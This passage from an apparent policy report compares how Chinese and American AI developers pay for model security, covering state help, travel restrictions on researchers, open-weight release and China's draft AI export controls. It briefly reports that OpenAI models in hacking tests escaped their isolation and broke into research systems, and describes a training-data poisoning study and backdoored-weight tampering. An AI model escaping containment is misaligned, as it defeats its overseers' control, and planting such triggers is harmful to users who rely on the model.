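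How much the rules burden a developer depends on which AI technologies Beijing counts as prohibited exports. If they include the methods for training a leading model, a Chinese developer could hardly run a research laboratory in Singapore or London, and would lose any researcher who insisted on living there. If the list is narrow, the rules will barely affect most companies. The rules apply to a company's projects, while separate exit restrictions apply to its people.

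The screening, the Manus decision and the outbound rules all keep know-how and ownership in China. None of them fixes software flaws, limits how fast data can leave a server or catches an employee who copies files for a foreign agency. They might even encourage theft, since a foreign company that cannot buy a Chinese developer or hire its engineers has fewer legal ways to get their know-how.

### What the American government supplies

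American agencies also give free advice. The September advisory on distillation, which anyone may share, describes how Chinese companies disguise their requests and recommends countermeasures. Developers have to build the countermeasures themselves, and they may have learned little from the advisory because they can see suspicious requests in their own records. Anthropic published its own 154-page report in the same week, with counts for each Chinese company.

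The government has more to offer against espionage. A developer sees only the attacks it detects against itself. An intelligence agency may know which suppliers a foreign service has compromised, which software flaws it is exploiting, or which recruiters work for it. Most of this information is classified. According to Mehta, Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

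Rosen's argument is strongest for SL4 and SL5, where the attacker is a state whose methods a company cannot learn from ordinary security firms. A warning about one corrupted component could save a developer from checking thousands. But intelligence only helps if somebody acts on it. Many of the weaknesses that keep the companies near SL3, such as broad employee access, are already known, and the companies could fix them without a briefing. Sharing is also risky for the agency, because a company that suddenly replaces a component may reveal to the foreign service that someone has discovered the tampering.

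It is unclear how much classified information the companies now receive. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats. More than a year later, Rosen was still calling for greater involvement, which suggests the work had not gone far enough. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, an office that would combine information on AI threats from different sources.

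*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". The headline concerns models that escape control, not theft. In one serious case, during OpenAI's own tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Measures against such escapes could also hinder thieves, but outsiders cannot tell whether the secret ones do.

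US government testers have helped find at least some security flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, examines models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the centre had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The public paid for this work, though it protected customers more than the model's weights.

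Testing can also be a burden, since the 30-day federal reviews of closed models, which Park contrasts with the treatment of open-weight ones, may delay a product by a month. Testers who review what a model can do also learn little about whether someone can steal it. For the reviews to count as security help, the testers would also have to attack the company's network, or at least inspect it. An inspection might make a considerable difference, judging by Anthropic's complaint that RAND rated its security without internal access.

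The US government also protects model weights when it is the customer. The versions of Claude that run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds are protected by the controls that the government requires for its own information, and its contracts presumably cover much of the cost. But if the same model or a similar one also runs in an ordinary data centre with weaker security, a thief can try to steal that one instead.

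For the rest, companies rely on the former intelligence and FBI officials they have hired. These hires know how foreign intelligence services operate and whom to call in Washington, but they cannot freely share current secrets. OpenAI describes its security as "a matter of national importance" in a statement that Constantin quotes. If that is right, taxpayers have a reason to pay for some of that security.

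Not everyone who wants more government involvement wants the government to pay for security. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise asks governments to require developers, and the companies that run their models, to secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer a rule to acting alone, because a company that slows its research to improve security falls behind its rivals unless they have to do the same.

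### Is Chinese state protection free?

A Chinese developer may well get some help for free that an American one has to buy, such as checks on investors and a warning from the Ministry of State Security. It may also get more help in secret. Chinese agencies do not publicize their work, so the lack of public evidence that they guard servers is weak evidence that they don't. If they do vet DeepSeek's engineers and monitor its network, DeepSeek could have the same protection as OpenAI with a much smaller security budget.

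Government help would still carry other risks for the company. Under the laws in the table, the officials who help a company can also examine its devices and obtain its data, and the company has little ability to refuse. Every official who can read a developer's secrets is another person whom a foreign agency might bribe. The state may also fail to secure the data it collects. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell records on about a billion people, apparently taken from a Shanghai police database. A developer also cannot be sure that the agencies will keep its methods from a state-owned competitor.

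The state also chooses what to protect, and its interests differ from the company's. Manus's owners wanted to sell, and could have refused Meta's offer themselves if they had not, so the government's intervention gave them no added security. It served the Chinese government's interests at their expense. Similarly, the investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot took up executives' time to protect data that belonged to others. Companies also have strong reason to comply with requests not set out in any law when a regulator can withdraw their products without going to court.

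Chinese developers can also benefit from their relationship with the government in ways unrelated to security. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was invited to meet China's leaders after the company's success, and that local governments began using its models. Such official favour may outweigh the burden of an inspection. But a start-up that hopes for foreign investors or a foreign buyer faces the controls and may not receive the favour.

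If the American government gave more help, it would probably attach more conditions. Classified briefings require cleared employees and secure rooms, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, so a developer might have to keep some of its best engineers out of discussions about protecting their own work. Government experts who test a company's defences would need to see its systems, and officials might then expect a say in how it runs them. American companies can still decline most of this help and pay for private protection instead, which Chinese law only partly allows their rivals to do.

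## What do travel and passport restrictions cost Chinese developers?

Some of China's leading AI researchers need permission to travel abroad and, according to reports from September 2026, some of their spouses and children now need it too. These exit restrictions, which can also require people to hand in their passports, cost Chinese developers little money. The greater harm is probably that some researchers never join them and some foreign contacts are lost, but no published study seems to have measured either effect. Most of the evidence about the restrictions comes from anonymous sources.

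### From advice to permission

At first the authorities only advised against travel. On 28 February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reported that officials discouraged executives in AI and robotics from visiting America or its allies unless absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand, and what they had done and whom they had met afterwards. According to GZERO Media (2025), there was no official ban, only warnings from officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai.

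Some of DeepSeek's staff faced firmer limits. In March 2025 The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had barred some of its model developers from traveling abroad freely. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*, which relays The Information's reporting, adds that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that it was unclear from the early reports whether the managers acted on their own or on government orders. The number of people affected was also unclear, but DeepSeek had only about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200.

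On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg, again relying on anonymous sources, reported that the controls also covered other private companies, including Alibaba. According to *Fortune*'s summary of the report, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), people whose advanced AI work the state considers strategically important need official approval before going abroad. They include founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether seniority or the type of work puts someone on the list.

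The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers collecting top researchers' passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes on government guidance. It suggests that the controls are spreading to several thousand researchers, but it gives no source for that number, and the authorities have not published a figure.

Private technology companies in China have only recently begun collecting employees' passports, but the practice is old in the public sector. Human Rights Watch found that it had long been common for senior officials and had since spread to staff at schools, universities and hospitals.

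### The national exit rules of September 2026

The only official step so far is a national regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the state news agency's announcement, lists among its aims the protection of travellers' rights and of national security. The regulation mostly concerns ordinary travel, including visa fraud, agencies that handle travel documents, and warnings about dangerous countries. Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates, lets the authorities stop three groups of Chinese citizens from leaving:

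- people who have served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, for six months to three years;
- people whose unlawful acts abroad endangered national security or interests, for six months to three years after they return;
- people who break rules on export control or technology trade in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

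AI developers have most reason to worry about the last group. Xinhua's Chinese text sets no time limit for these bans, and the commerce ministry or another central department can impose one without going to court. The department must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but not if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher might therefore first learn of a ban at the airport.

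Under the regulation, the authorities can bar someone from travelling only if that person has broken a rule, according to Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. AI researchers do not need approval for every trip, and their job or employer alone is not grounds for a ban. But Song and Guan list AI researchers among those who should take particular care, and they warn that a conversation or remote access to a computer could count as an export of technology. Asia Times reports that the clause names no industries and that Chinese commentators expect it to apply mainly to batteries, solar panels and rare earths.

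Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, considers the regulation's new grounds for exit bans an expansion of the state's powers. However, as Human Rights Watch had noted earlier, the existing exit law already allowed a ban on anyone who "may endanger national security or interests", which is broader than the new clause. The regulation may therefore matter more as a warning than as a new power. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies it only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

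Bloomberg's anonymous sources described approvals that researchers need even if they have done nothing wrong. The published regulation does not explain these approvals, because it applies to people who have broken a rule. The approvals must rest on other powers, unpublished instructions or pressure on employers. This is probably worse for researchers than a published rule, because they cannot look up who decides, how long a decision takes or how to appeal.

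### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026, citing its sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip-making executives now also need permission for even a short trip abroad. Two of the sources said that government agencies had already told several specialists about this, as the Ukrainian site Internetua recounts. Beijing plans to extend the requirement to more people over time.

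Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, includes three qualifications from the report. The measures do not stop all the listed people and their relatives from travelling, and it is unclear whether every listed person's family needs permission. There is no evidence that the sale of Manus to Meta, which Beijing reversed, led directly to the new limits.

China had already used similar controls in the rare-earth industry. Asia Times reports that after foreign companies began recruiting veterans of state-owned producers, authorities in parts of the country made the families of key staff apply well in advance for foreign travel. Key staff also had to tell the Communist Party if their children planned to study abroad.

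One espionage case suggests why officials pay attention to families. A rare-earth manager surnamed Cheng received about $510,000 for state secrets and used the money to support his wife and daughter abroad. A court sentenced him to eleven and a half years in prison. Relatives who remain in China also give a travelling executive a strong reason to return.

### What the restrictions protect against

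The restrictions are reportedly meant to stop leaks, keep foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology, and protect executives from arrest. In 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for almost three years. According to Timsina, Chinese officials worried that the United States might use an AI executive as a bargaining chip in the same way.

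Exit restrictions work well against some threats and hardly at all against others. The ratings below are inferences from how each threat works.

| Threat | Protection from an exit restriction |
|---|---|
| A foreign company hires an engineer to work abroad | Strong |
| A foreign government detains or pressures a traveller | Strong |
| A researcher reveals a method at a foreign conference | Moderate; the researcher can still talk online or at home |
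| A foreign agency recruits an employee inside China | Weak |
| A hacker abroad copies the weights | Almost none |

Hackers can attack a server in Hangzhou remotely, whether or not its engineers travel. A travel ban might stop a spy from tampering with a researcher's laptop in a foreign hotel and stealing a login, but a company could get much of that protection by lending travellers an empty laptop. So a Chinese developer with strict travel limits still has to pay for almost all the defences against remote weight theft that an American developer needs.

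The case for restrictions is stronger for know-how, which people carry in their heads, and RAND also recommends strict travel rules to protect it at the higher security levels. But China's restrictions could create a new weakness, because an engineer who cannot openly take a job in California may be more willing to listen to a foreign agency that offers a way out. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

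### The possible costs

Chinese developers may have to pay employees more to compensate them for giving up foreign travel. If DeepSeek paid its 130 employees $200,000 each (an invented figure) and had to add 10 per cent, the raises would cost $2.6 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Developers would more likely suffer a serious loss if the restrictions deterred a few exceptional people whom no plausible raise could attract.

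China has the most to lose if the restrictions deter researchers abroad from returning. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. All had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

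The ten who returned were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. If the prospect of losing a passport had deterred just two of them from returning, Moonshot might not have been founded in China.

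These figures cannot measure the effect of the restrictions. Sheehan and Zhuang published them in December 2025, before Bloomberg reported wider controls, and most of the six years the data cover came before even the DeepSeek reports. The Next Web cites an 89 per cent fall in AI-talent migration to the United States since 2017, but that period also began long before the restrictions, and the figure does not separate Chinese researchers from others.

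First-hand accounts would help, but no researcher subject to the restrictions appears to have described them publicly under their own name. Researchers who want permission to travel again have good reason not to speak openly.

The evidence on conferences and business trips is a little more concrete. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, though it is unclear whether he did so on official advice. Another founder of a major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to America in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources.

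Researchers who can't attend a conference can still read the papers and watch the talks from home. They mainly miss the informal conversations in which people explain what failed, which results they distrust and who might be looking for a job. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, on the effect of both countries' limits: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Li expects students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs to become less mobile, while the elite may still have the resources to cross borders. China's exit restrictions partly reverse that pattern because they target the elite.

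Less contact also means that fewer Chinese methods leak out. Whether a developer gains or loses overall depends partly on how advanced it is, because a company that is behind usually learns more from such conversations than it gives away. The restrictions would therefore be a net loss for Chinese developers still catching up with the best American models, and a net gain for one with an important method that nobody else has.

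The restrictions may also hurt developers' business abroad. A founder who needs permission to travel cannot promise to meet a customer in Singapore next week. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* expects the new exit rules, together with those on outbound investment, to make Chinese companies more cautious and slow technology deals. Song and Guan advise companies to check before a trip what technical staff will discuss, and to keep written records. For most trips these steps mean some paperwork, but an unclear rule may lead a careful company to cancel trips that the authorities would have allowed.

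A founder who sells to a foreign company takes a greater personal risk. When Beijing made Meta give up Manus, it also stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to Nusca. Other founders will have noticed, and some may set up their next company abroad before they have anything that Beijing wants to keep.

Newtalk relays Bloomberg's view that some engineers may have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work in China and a life abroad. Engineers who expect to lose the freedom to travel once they join an important project have a reason to leave before joining. They would take few secrets with them, so their departure would do little harm to security, but China would lose decades of their work. The controls could therefore keep current experts in the country while driving away some future ones. This is plausible, but no data yet confirm it.

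### Is keeping talent at home a gain?

Chinese developers may benefit from the restrictions overall. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who took doctorates in the United States stayed there long term, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. If people who leave rarely come back, stopping one departure could give a developer many years of a researcher's work and deny that work to a foreign rival.

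China depends less than it once did on people who trained abroad. According to a Hoover Institution and Stanford University study reported in DIGITIMES's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, China now produces researchers who work on leading models and have never trained or worked abroad. Chinese institutions' share of the researchers in the NeurIPS samples rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. A developer that can hire most of its staff from Chinese universities loses less when a researcher abroad decides not to return.

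The restrictions may even save employers money. An engineer who cannot accept an offer from Meta has less power to demand a raise from Alibaba, so employees bear part of the cost. The saving is limited because Chinese rivals can still hire the engineer. The restrictions help Chinese employers as a group against foreign ones, but they don't stop ByteDance from acquiring DeepSeek's methods by hiring its engineers.

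How much China gains from exit restrictions depends on how many people would otherwise have left. Suppose five of a developer's 100 researchers would take jobs abroad in the next few years. A restriction can keep at most those five, but it makes working there less attractive for everyone. If it deters six equally good recruits, the developer ends up with fewer researchers than it would have without the restriction.

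The number of researchers who would have left without a ban may well be small. Chinese companies now train some of the world's best models, and Sheehan and Zhuang point out that researchers can do such work there without moving across the world or working in a second language. As these jobs improve, a ban makes less difference to how many researchers stay. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, a research centre, made a similar point in a newspaper interview quoted by Nusca, saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

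For the next year or two, the restrictions might still help an established developer more than they hurt it, because its key staff cannot leave and the effect on recruitment takes time to appear. They are more likely to become a net harm to start-ups with international ambitions and to companies that want to bring back people like Yang. How quickly this happens may depend mostly on how many people Beijing adds to its list.

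### Limits on staff in the United States

American developers vet and monitor their employees, and some have closed parts of their offices, but their staff can leave. Western governments control exports and watch the movements of people with security clearances, but the Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that a private AI researcher, even one close to the frontier, is ordinarily free to take a better job elsewhere. A developer can therefore lose its know-how to any rival that makes a high enough offer.

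American developers have more trouble with limits on who may enter the country. A Carnegie Endowment analysis sorted the first Trump administration's measures into three groups: national-security rules against illicit technology transfer, general immigration limits, and pandemic travel bans. Only the first group clearly counts as a security burden. The others may make hiring just as difficult, but the government did not adopt them to protect technology from theft.

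From 2018, Chinese researchers in America faced long delays in renewing visas, Sheehan and Zhuang write, which left some unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Several said customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices. Prosecutors charged some Chinese researchers, but many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the government.

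Most established researchers did not leave despite these pressures. Of the 87 who remained, 41 now work for American companies. The pressures may have done more to discourage newcomers. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's talented researchers are choosing to stay in China from the start, although better jobs there could explain much of the change. The Quincy Institute warns that overly broad American restrictions shrink research capacity and push talent elsewhere, and it recommends tight controls only in clearly defined sensitive fields.

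Visa trouble can also discourage travel. A Chinese engineer at an American developer may skip a conference in Europe for fear of waiting months for a new visa. But the engineer can still go, and can leave for good if conditions become intolerable, whereas a listed researcher at DeepSeek may need permission, which can be refused. By making it harder for young Chinese researchers to move to America, Washington also reduces the number whom Beijing's restrictions might drive away.

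China's exit rules can also affect American developers because they apply to Chinese citizens who live abroad. Officials could bar a Chinese researcher who works in San Francisco from leaving China after a family visit if they decide that the researcher's work broke Chinese technology-export rules. The American employer would then lose the researcher for as long as the ban lasted.

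## What is left to steal from a developer that publishes its weights?

Travel limits protect what Chinese researchers know, but many of their employers let anyone download the models themselves. A developer does not need to limit staff access or outbound data to protect a published model, or worry about how well each cloud company secures its copy. Open release therefore seems to remove the largest item a developer would otherwise have to protect.

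A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to protect them from theft, but it usually has a newer model in training, as well as private data, code and methods worth stealing. Some Chinese developers, most notably Alibaba, also withhold their best weights. Open release therefore removes only part of the cost of security, and a developer can lose that saving by changing its release policy.

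### Kimi K3 before and after release

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a recent example of how the need for protection changes over a model's life. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the weights in case a machine fails, and the later copies are nearly as good as the finished model. K3's training dates do not seem to be public, but DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, published in December 2024, took just under two months. K3 is much larger and also needed further training and tests, so it was probably worth stealing for at least several weeks before its release.

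Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a Chinese statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *China* (2026), a 28 July note from the consultancy AKE Group, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and that Moonshot calls it the largest open-weight system yet built. Independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

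A thief who copied K3 in early July would have had one of the world's best models perhaps a few weeks before everyone else. That lead might matter to a rival preparing its own launch, but it is a small gain for the kind of operation RAND's SL4 is meant to stop. Once Moonshot posted the weights, there was no reason to steal them. By mid-November Moonshot also had a successor, K3.1 Pro.

Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. It offered a limited preview on 11 November and opened the model to all QwenCloud customers on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Launching a closed model makes its weights harder to protect, because it creates more copies of them. The weights also remain worth stealing for as long as customers would pay to use the model.

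The previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, had come out at the start of August (SiliconANGLE, *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters*, 2026), so it was Alibaba's newest for about 15 weeks. Suppose a developer finishes a model five weeks before launch and replaces it 15 weeks after. The developer has to guard the weights for all 20 weeks if the model is closed, and for longer if it stays on sale after being replaced, but only for the five weeks before launch if the model is open.

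The developer's costs do not fall in the same proportion. Moonshot presumably began work on K3.1 Pro around the time it released K3, and a developer that always has another model in training needs a secure training network all year. Open release mainly saves the cost of protecting the copies that serve customers. A developer may also not know during training whether it will publish a model, and it has to guard the weights from the start if it wants to be able to keep them private.

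The saving also depends on how much stolen weights are worth. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what would happen if models stopped growing and improved mainly by using more computing power for each answer. Running a stolen model at scale would then cost far more than the thief had saved on training. Both stolen and published weights would be worth less, and open release would save the developer less. Only part of this scenario has happened, because developers have since increased computing power for training as well as for answers. But K3 is already expensive to run. Just holding it in memory, at one byte per weight, would take 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

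### What stays secret

A developer's next model is probably its most valuable remaining secret. Whoever steals it gets abilities that nobody can download yet, and might also learn when the developer plans to launch it and at what price. Developers also make models they never publish, such as versions without safety training and specialised models that grade other models' answers during training.

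Training data usually stays private too. Published weights do not contain a readable copy of the data, although a model can sometimes repeat passages from it. A rival would want to know which sources the developer used, what it filtered out and how it mixed the rest. The rival would also want the practice problems used to train the model to write software or carry out long tasks, since these take skilled people a long time to make.

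*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish source code along with their weights. Often this is the code that runs the finished model, while the training code stays private. DeepSeek went further on 20 October 2026 and published DeepInfer, the internal software it uses to serve its models efficiently, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). Most developers would treat such software as a trade secret because it lowers the cost of every answer they sell.

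Chinese developers also publish many of their methods in technical papers. These papers describe what worked, but they rarely give every setting or list the experiments that failed. Knowing those details can save a rival months of work, and they are about as useful to a thief whether or not the developer publishes its weights. A developer with open weights therefore still needs to vet its staff, divide its network into zones and watch for insider theft.

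Finally, a developer that runs its own service holds customer data. Publishing the weights helps a little, because a hospital that runs K3 on its own computers never sends its patients' records to Moonshot. But it doesn't protect the data of people who use the developer's own service. DeepSeek also has an app and a paid service, and the unprotected database that Wiz found in 2025 contained chats from its users.

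### Protecting a public file from tampering

The developer of an open-weight model still has to prevent anyone from secretly changing the weights. An attacker could break into the developer's account on a site such as Hugging Face and replace the files with a version that, for example, writes insecure code whenever a prompt names a certain company. Hosting sites themselves can also be breached, as happened in 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into one.

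Developers can prevent most such swaps cheaply. They run the file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, sign the fingerprint with a secret key and publish the signed fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint, so anyone who checks a download will notice the change. They then have to guard the signing key, which is far smaller than the weights and can stay in a device that never reveals it.

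A signature does not help if the attacker changed the model before the developer signed it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding only 250 poisoned documents to the training data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and it is uncertain how well the method would work for more harmful behavior in a model 200 times larger. Still, an open-weight developer has as much reason as a closed one to control who can alter its training data and code.

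Tampering with an open model could also do more lasting damage. A closed developer that finds a hidden trigger can replace the model on its own servers. Moonshot could publish a corrected K3, but it could not make anyone delete the old one. Users also modify open models and share the results. According to Luong, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026, and Alibaba cannot check them all.

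### Which Chinese developers still publish their best models?

In March, Luong described China as having gone "all in" on open-source AI. By late 2026, that was no longer true of every leading Chinese developer.

| Developer | Models | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Published; unclear for the newer K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Published |
| DeepSeek | Main V and R series | Published so far; registered in October for further open release |
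| MiniMax | Some recent and forthcoming models | Registered in October for open release and overseas licensing |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Withheld |
| ByteDance | Main Doubao models | Generally withheld |

EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had made GLM-5.3 available for download by 22 October. Moonshot's plans for its strongest models are less certain. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) names Moonshot's K3.1 Pro as a rival that Qwen4-Max beat on coding benchmarks, but the name "Pro" alone does not show whether the weights are public.

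Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max is the clearest sign of a move towards closed models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the release with the company's earlier flagships. The change is smaller than that contrast suggests, because Alibaba also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing smaller models. However, Qwen4-Max outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 at coding in Alibaba's own tests, so the company now has closed weights that foreign rivals might well want.

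Alibaba therefore has to protect Qwen4-Max for as long as it offers the model, much as Anthropic protects Claude. This is easier for Alibaba in one respect, because it owns a large cloud business and does not need other companies to host the weights. It can also keep the weights in China and still serve foreign customers over the internet, though responses might be slower.

### The July 2026 talks and the October draft

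Beijing could also force developers to keep their weights private. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 8 July 2026). Concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made officials more eager to protect domestic technology.

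According to a policy brief published the next day by FDD (2026), an American think tank, the Ministry of Commerce was considering simple licences for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones, whether open or closed. It also discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Such penalties would be hard to enforce for open models, because people can distil them on their own computers without sending the developer any requests it could notice.

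Later in July the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people involved, that the ministry had discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights and the export of important training data. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service, according to OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Developers would have had to guard each model's weights for as long as it was in service, and would also have lost the foreign users who want to run models themselves.

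The proposal that followed on 16 October was much milder and contained no criminal penalties for distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled exports but exclude technology already public through open release or academic papers. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that new open-source releases would receive automatic licences, so a company could go ahead almost as soon as it reported the release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the controls also exclude access through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

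The spokesperson said that officials had consulted major companies before writing the draft, which fits the reports of the July talks. The companies may have persuaded the ministry to drop the strictest ideas, though no public record confirms this. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* had given another reason for restraint, which is that limits on open models could undermine Beijing's claim to offer poorer countries an alternative to expensive American AI.

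Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the list is still a draft. They must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, cited in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). If two companies could finish within six days, the paperwork is probably a small burden. The founder of one Chinese start-up welcomed the clearer rules, saying in Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) that companies had been too cautious abroad because they had to guess what was legal.

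The draft mostly controls know-how. According to Cailian Press, it covers methods for training large models, systems of AI agents and high-performance computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) distinguishes using a Chinese model online from moving the underlying technology to another country, which Beijing wants to oversee more closely. Chinese officials evidently think that developers that publish their weights still have a good deal to protect.

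One part of the draft could still restrict open release. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code by itself, and would require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws. Strong general models increasingly have both abilities. If officials applied the ban to general models that can generate and alter malicious code, developers could not publish those models' weights. Chinese developers would then have to keep their most capable models private and guard them. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

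### Why developers publish their weights

Developers seem to publish their weights mainly to gain users. Openness also saves them money on security, but that is probably not why they choose it. Luong describes a loop in which cheap, open models attract users, who improve and adapt them, which attracts more users. This lets a little-known company in Beijing or Hangzhou reach developers around the world without a foreign sales team. Customers who distrust a Chinese service can run the model on their own machines and keep control of their data.

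Openness also builds a developer's reputation. DeepSeek owes its fame to R1, which it published in January 2025. Outsiders can test an open model themselves instead of relying on the developer's claims about its quality. Openness helps with recruitment too, because researchers like to work where they can publish.

American export controls give Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights, because the controls limit the supply of the best chips. A company that uses most of its chips for training has few left to serve customers. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies elsewhere can run the model on their own chips, and the developer gains users it could not have served itself.

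Alibaba's behaviour supports these explanations. It is a large cloud company with many chips and an established sales force, so it gains less when others run its models and loses more when they compete with its own service. Moonshot and DeepSeek are smaller and have more to gain from free distribution. Alibaba became less willing to publish its weights as its models became more attractive to thieves, whereas it should have become more willing if security costs were the main motive.

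*Beyond DeepSeek*, a study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, finds that state support has substantially helped Chinese open-weight development but is not guaranteed to continue. The study also considers it uncertain whether wide adoption will bring in enough money in the long run.

### What openness costs

An open-weight developer saves on security but gives up revenue, because any cloud company can sell access to the same model. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, according to Stan. In an example where every other figure is invented, a developer sells a trillion tokens a day at that price and spends $1 per million running the model. It earns about $180 million a year after running costs. If it published the weights and competition pushed the price down to $1.10, it would earn about $37 million. To make up the difference, it would have to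 save more than $140 million a year on security.

The actual loss may be smaller. Many people who download a free model would never have paid for it, and some later become customers. The original developer may also run the model more cheaply than its imitators. Another Yicai headline from October put DeepSeek's revenue at $38 per chip per hour, so a company that publishes its weights can still sell its own service. Paid licences, which MiniMax's registration also covers, can recover some money from large foreign users.

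A developer that publishes its weights loses control over its model, just as it would after a theft. Attackers can also study the weights to find prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those prompts against companies that have built products on the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can expect to lose almost nothing if they are stolen, partly because it has already given away what a thief would take. Publishing costs little if the company wanted wide distribution anyway, but it may cost far more than good security if the company could have sold exclusive access to one of the world's best models.

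### American open-weight models

American developers make the same saving when they publish weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and Google publishes a family of small models called Gemma. Neither company has to guard those files. But both keep their strongest models closed, so the open releases barely reduce the protection they need. Alibaba now has a similar mix of a closed flagship and smaller open models.

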